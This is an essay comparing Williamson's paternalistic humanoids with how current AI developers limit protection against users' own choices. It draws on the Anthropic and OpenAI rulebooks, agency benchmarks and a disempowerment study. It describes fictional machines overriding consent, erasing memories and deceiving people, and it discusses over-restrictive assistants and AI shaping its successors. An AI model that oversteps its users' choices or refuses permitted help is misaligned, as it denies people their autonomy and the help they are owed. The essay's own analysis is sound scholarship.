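Consent alone does not separate glanding from the humanoids' surgery, because Sledge gave consent of a kind. When he gave up his exemption, a humanoid asked whether he wished to accept their total service, and he nodded and whispered, "I do." He thought he was dying, and nobody mentioned his memory. A human surgeon who took this as permission to operate on a patient's brain would deserve to lose their licence.

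Imagine a widower in Two Rivers who has grieved for twenty years. In the humanoids' first week, while he still has his car, his tools and his novels, he asks them to take the grief away. They tell him truthfully which memories will go with it, and after a month's thought he still wants the operation. A hedonist would approve, and so would someone who defines benefit as getting what you want, because his wishes before and after the operation agree. An objective-list theorist might count the lost memories as a harm, but that alone wouldn't entitle anybody to stop him. If the humanoids operated only on people like him, they would be much more like the Minds.

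His consent would settle less if the operation also made him permanently unable to object to the humanoids. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". The widower would likewise be using one free choice to give up all later ones, including the choice to complain that the surgeons had cheated him.

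Suppose a humanoid offers Aurora an operation once all the bans are in place. It explains everything honestly, and she agrees because nothing else she is allowed to do would make her feel better. She understands the choice, and given what is left to her she may well be right. But her answer is like those of De Brigard's students who were told that their real lives were in prison. Their preference for the machine mainly shows how much they disliked the prison. In his 2018 survey, Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter the machine, though he warned that he had tested many variables and had not yet corrected for doing so. If misery does make people more willing to accept, the humanoids can get more consent by making untreated life worse.

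Having only one bearable option doesn't always spoil consent. A climber with his arm trapped under a boulder may agree to an amputation because he will die without it, and the surgeon who performs it does him no wrong. Aurora's case is different because the humanoids that provide the treatment also created the situation that makes it her only bearable option. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which introduced the experience machine, holds that when other people have narrowed someone's options, whether her choice is still voluntary depends on whether they had a right to act as they did.

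By that rule, we have to judge the bans before we can judge Aurora's consent. A defender who thinks the humanoids were entitled to close her kitchen can compare them to a court that takes away a drunk driver's licence and then offers him treatment, which he can validly accept. A critic who thinks they had no such right will say that they are offering her relief from an injury they inflicted. Both could agree that it would be fairer for the humanoids to give everything back, wait until she was used to having it, and then repeat the offer.

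## How AI developers now limit protection against a user's own choices

The humanoids could limit Aurora to what they offered because they had already removed her other options. Today's AI assistants don't have that power. An assistant can refuse to help with a plan or advise against it, but it can't lock the kitchen, and a person who dislikes its answer can ask another assistant or a friend. Even a fussy assistant therefore has far less control over people than a humanoid. For the same reason, an assistant's respect for people's choices is weak evidence of how it would behave with a humanoid's powers. But the companies that make assistants have had to write down how far a machine should protect people from themselves, and researchers have begun to check how the assistants behave.

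Robert Silverberg, the anthologist who reprinted Williamson's story, made a more literal comparison in a 2024 column for *Asimov's Science Fiction*. He called "With Folded Hands" probably the best story ever written about robots, and suggested that Optimus, the human-shaped robot that Elon Musk's Tesla is developing, brings the humanoids to life along with their worst drawbacks. Optimus does look like the humanoids, but Tesla can rewrite its software and an owner could switch it off, whereas nobody can change the order the humanoids follow. The version Silverberg wrote about had more in common with the androids that Underhill couldn't sell. His comparison would better fit a company that ran millions of household robots from its own computers, because those computers would be something like the humanoids' central brain, whatever orders they gave the robots.

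### One climb under two sets of rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long document describing the character and priorities it tries to train into its assistant, Claude. The counterpart for ChatGPT is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), whose October 2025 text gives many worked examples. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly to add rules about teenagers and to clarify how assistants handle false premises. The notes mention no change to the rules for adults who take physical risks.

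Suppose a woman with ten years' experience asks for help planning a long solo rock climb without a rope. The climb is legal and endangers almost nobody else, but a fall would kill her.

Anthropic's constitution covers her case almost exactly. When a legal activity would endanger only the person who asks, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid lecturing people or being condescending about their ability to make their own decisions. Claude might therefore mention the danger once and then help her plan for the weather, the descent and the hardest section.

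OpenAI's rules are harder to apply. An assistant should consider how risky the activity is and how much skill the user needs to manage the risk. In one example, somebody on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw, and the approved reply assumes the person is a beginner and recommends professional guidance. In another, somebody is chopping vegetables with a loose grip. Here OpenAI counts it as a violation to recommend only professional guidance or to exclaim that the person is going to get hurt, neither of which tells them how to chop more safely.

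A separate rule forbids detailed steps for activities that "could harm people". Its literal wording covers a climber who might harm only herself, though OpenAI's examples involve explosives, a dangerous virus and illegal drugs. ChatGPT could reasonably give her general safety advice and withhold details of the route. It could also give her fuller help, because OpenAI wants assistants to maximise users' autonomy where this is safe, and to respect their final decisions.

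Small changes to the story make both companies more protective:

| The climber | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Is an experienced adult | Advise according to the risk and her skill | Weigh her welfare against her autonomy, generally favouring autonomy |
| Hints that she doesn't want to come back down | Treat this as a possible suicide risk, offer support and urge her to get help | Give basic safety information and direct her to emergency help |
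| Is sixteen | Take no part in dangerous activities; suggest something safer and encourage her to involve a parent | Take her likely age into account |
| Has given the assistant access to her email | Don't write to anyone outside the agreed task, even for her own good | Raise concerns or decline, in preference to drastic action |

The last row differs most from Williamson's story. OpenAI does not let an assistant exceed its agreed task, even when the assistant thinks doing so would be in the user's interest. For example, an assistant oversteps if it announces that it is calling the police when a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house. The company keeps more power for itself than it gives the assistant, since its staff may review an imminent threat of serious physical harm and then refer it to law enforcement.

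In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant is watching on video when a cook walks away from a lit burner. The assistant should stay silent, because a warning at this point would be premature, whereas Williamson's humanoids would already have taken the stove away. If dark smoke then rises from the pan, the assistant should mention the smoke and ask the cook to be careful.

### What "safety" means in these documents

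Anthropic ranks safety above Claude's other values, and its constitution defines being safe mostly as not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. This priority is meant to keep correction possible, whereas the Prime Directive led the humanoids to prevent it. Claude also has a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. None of these prohibitions protects a competent adult from a risk that falls only on that adult, which fits Mill's rule.

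The two companies differ more over whether an assistant should have any aim of doing people good. Anthropic wants Claude to care about its users' long-term well-being and to treat paternalism as disrespectful, so the Claude it describes resembles a Mind with very little power. OpenAI tries to leave this aim out of its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue it autonomously, partly because of the value of human autonomy. A machine that followed this rule could not have a standing order like the humanoids', even if it had their powers.

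OpenAI's approach relies on the people giving the instructions. An assistant with no aims of its own won't decide to protect the people of Two Rivers from their own choices, but it might help a government that had decided to. Anthropic's approach relies on training having produced the right kind of care. Both companies also keep the final say. A user who thinks Claude is too protective can argue with it or stop using it, but only Anthropic can change the constitution.

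Users can't always find out what the limits are, either. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticised the constitution for saying very little about Anthropic's more specific guidelines. The constitution mentions that these guidelines may determine, for example, how far Claude goes in giving medical, legal or psychological advice, but it doesn't explain what they are based on. A climber with a heart condition could read the whole document without learning how much Claude would tell her about the risk.

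### Measuring conduct apart from manner

A company can publish admirable rules and still train a model that doesn't follow them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said of the company's rules for teenagers that unless it measures how its models behave, "intentions are ultimately just words". GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* takes the remark from a TechCrunch report.

HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark that scored assistants on simulated requests, is better than most tests at separating what an assistant does from how it sounds. It has 500 requests for each of six behaviours. In one set, the user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, promises to act on the answer, and gives reasons why the assistant should choose. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the typical reply expressed hesitation, as if leaving the decision to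 the user, but then recommended a course of action.

The results for this test are very different from those for the one in which users hold an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes:

| Developer | Leaves an important decision to the user | Supports an unusual priority |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% | 25.1% |
| Meta | 30.3% | 56.2% |
| xAI | 17.8% | 52.0% |

The percentages are average scores, with higher scores meaning more support for the user's agency. Anthropic's models pushed back more in both tests, which raised their scores in the first and lowered them in the second. The models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were more willing to do as the user asked. So developers can't protect people's agency just by making models more obedient or more resistant.

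A critic of paternalism might also object to the first test, because an assistant scores well by protecting the simulated user's autonomy even though the user has asked it to decide. The user often explains that the stress of deciding is too much. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of agency are contested and warn developers not to try to maximise the scores.

To check the automatic grading, the researchers also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while an individual's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The model was therefore a fairly good substitute for a panel of people, but the people disagreed considerably about what counts as supporting someone's agency.

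Developers can change these behaviours quickly, and not always for the better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent on a test of whether an assistant declines to become a user's partner or close companion, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are better evidence of how much training can change an assistant's behaviour than of how current assistants behave.

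### Whether users welcome it

Real users, unlike simulated ones, can regret their choices. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, looking for those that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers used software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

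Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though that could still be more than a thousand conversations in the sample. The risk was higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users asked Claude what to send a romantic interest, apparently sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes a hundred times in one conversation. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Claude had no power to stop them, whereas people in Two Rivers had to ask a machine to open the bathroom door.

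In ratings that users chose to submit, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind also received more approval than average. Some people felt differently after sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The ratings don't prove that people want to give up their judgement. Users who submit ratings may be unusual, and they usually do so before they know how the advice turned out. But Sharma and colleagues allow that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone, which collecting ratings later would not remove. The finding is awkward for any company that trains its models on user approval. The researchers tested the kind of model that developers use in training to predict which replies people prefer. It sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, though its makers had trained it to favour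 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

In the same ratings data, these risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Possible reasons are changes in the models, in who submits ratings, or in how much those people trust AI.

By this study's definition, Sledge is badly disempowered after his operation, because he believes a false story about a tumour. Underhill is mostly not disempowered, even when he faces a door he isn't allowed to open, because he understands his situation and his values are his own. Sharma and colleagues deliberately set aside how many options a person has, so even a prisoner can count as empowered. That is sensible for studying a chatbot, which can mislead people but can't lock them in. A low disempowerment score would be much less reassuring for a machine that ran the town.

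### Restricting adults to protect the vulnerable

A reply that suits most adults can be dangerous for somebody in a crisis, and an AI assistant often can't tell which of them it is talking to. Even the gentlest humanoid would face this problem, which has divided AI companies and their customers since 2025.

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. GuardML reports that the company's systems had flagged 377 messages about self-harm without interrupting the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In October it updated its model to recognise distress better. It was already sending sensitive parts of conversations to models that it thought would handle them more carefully, and it said ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering "when asked". Many adults objected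 to being switched from the model they had chosen because of something they had written.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of the complaint that same month. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to treat adults like adults, including by allowing erotica for those who had verified their age. Two weeks later the revised Model Spec still ruled out erotica in most contexts, though OpenAI was exploring what users had called a "grown-up mode".

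Both sides have a case. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. In 300,000 conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 that show such signs, along with 5,980 others. About seven in eight flagged conversations would therefore not need extra precautions. Adding a sentence about a helpline to those conversations seems a small burden for the sake of reaching the 900, but refusing to discuss death with a novelist or a nurse is a much greater one.

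OpenAI has mainly responded by separating users by age. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets stricter rules for people under 18 on subjects such as dangerous activities, body image and romantic roleplay. Mill made a similar exception for children. But adults can be suicidal too, so a user's age does not settle how cautious an assistant should be with the climber.

### The case for promoting flourishing

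All these rules aim to prevent harm. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that preventing harm is necessary but not enough. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness but much less about what makes a life go well. An assistant could likewise pass every safety test and still flatter people or waste their time. They want developers to aim for human flourishing as well, including health, meaning, character and close relationships. They expect this to make some harms rarer, because a model that supported people would be less inclined to flatter them.

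The humanoids would have agreed with this proposal, which warns that it could turn into paternalism if a system has hidden ideas about the good life, pushes everybody towards them and calls this benevolent. To prevent this, the proposal distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a machine to help her live up to her own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. It says that people who want a machine that simply follows instructions should be able to have one. It also calls for many separate bodies to oversee such systems, so that no single institution decides what flourishing means.

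This would rule out most of what happens in Two Rivers, where one central brain decides what happiness is. Its implications are less clear when a person's own wishes conflict. Suppose a woman asks her assistant on Monday to help her stop smoking, then tells it on Friday night to order cigarettes. If it obeys at once, it gives her little help just when she needs it. If it refuses and she can't override it, it is restricting her for her own good, even though she asked for this. A reasonable compromise would let her cancel the arrangement at any time but make the assistant first remind her what she had wanted. Aurora could cancel her free trial in this way, but not the complete service that followed.

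Most people never change their settings, so keeping the default is not clear evidence of consent. In practice, whoever chooses the default decides how much guidance people get. Companies can't rely on approval ratings to establish consent either, because users gave high ratings to the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues.

### The argument of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI executives argued in public about how much power machines should eventually have. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article's summary mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box", a phrase that a critic could also apply to one of the Culture's Orbitals. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's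 chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Two of Amodei's competitors disagreed without naming his company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

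Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He opposed letting AI govern society but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it complete a task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and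 The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Everyone quoted sells AI, and Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public only the week before, so these statements are poor evidence of what the companies will do. But Amodei's distinction is worth testing against Williamson's story, because the people of Two Rivers never vote to let the humanoids govern. The humanoids take over tasks, from directing traffic to assisting judges. By the time people notice that the machines are in charge, the machines already do every task that people could have refused to hand over.

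A democracy could keep the two things apart, but only if its officials could still reject a machine's work and get the job done another way. This may be hardest with coding, the task that AI companies know best. The Straits Times also reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September. Writing code is a task, but some of this code helps build the next Claude, and a machine that shapes its successors has some influence over what they will value. Amodei seems to see the difficulty, since he said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

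His principle would also exclude the Culture, where people can vote but can't make a Mind carry out the result. A Mind could fairly easily follow the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written for cases like the climber's. But the executives' public statements about who should govern are closer to the views of Horza, the mercenary who fought the Culture because its people had left the machines in charge.
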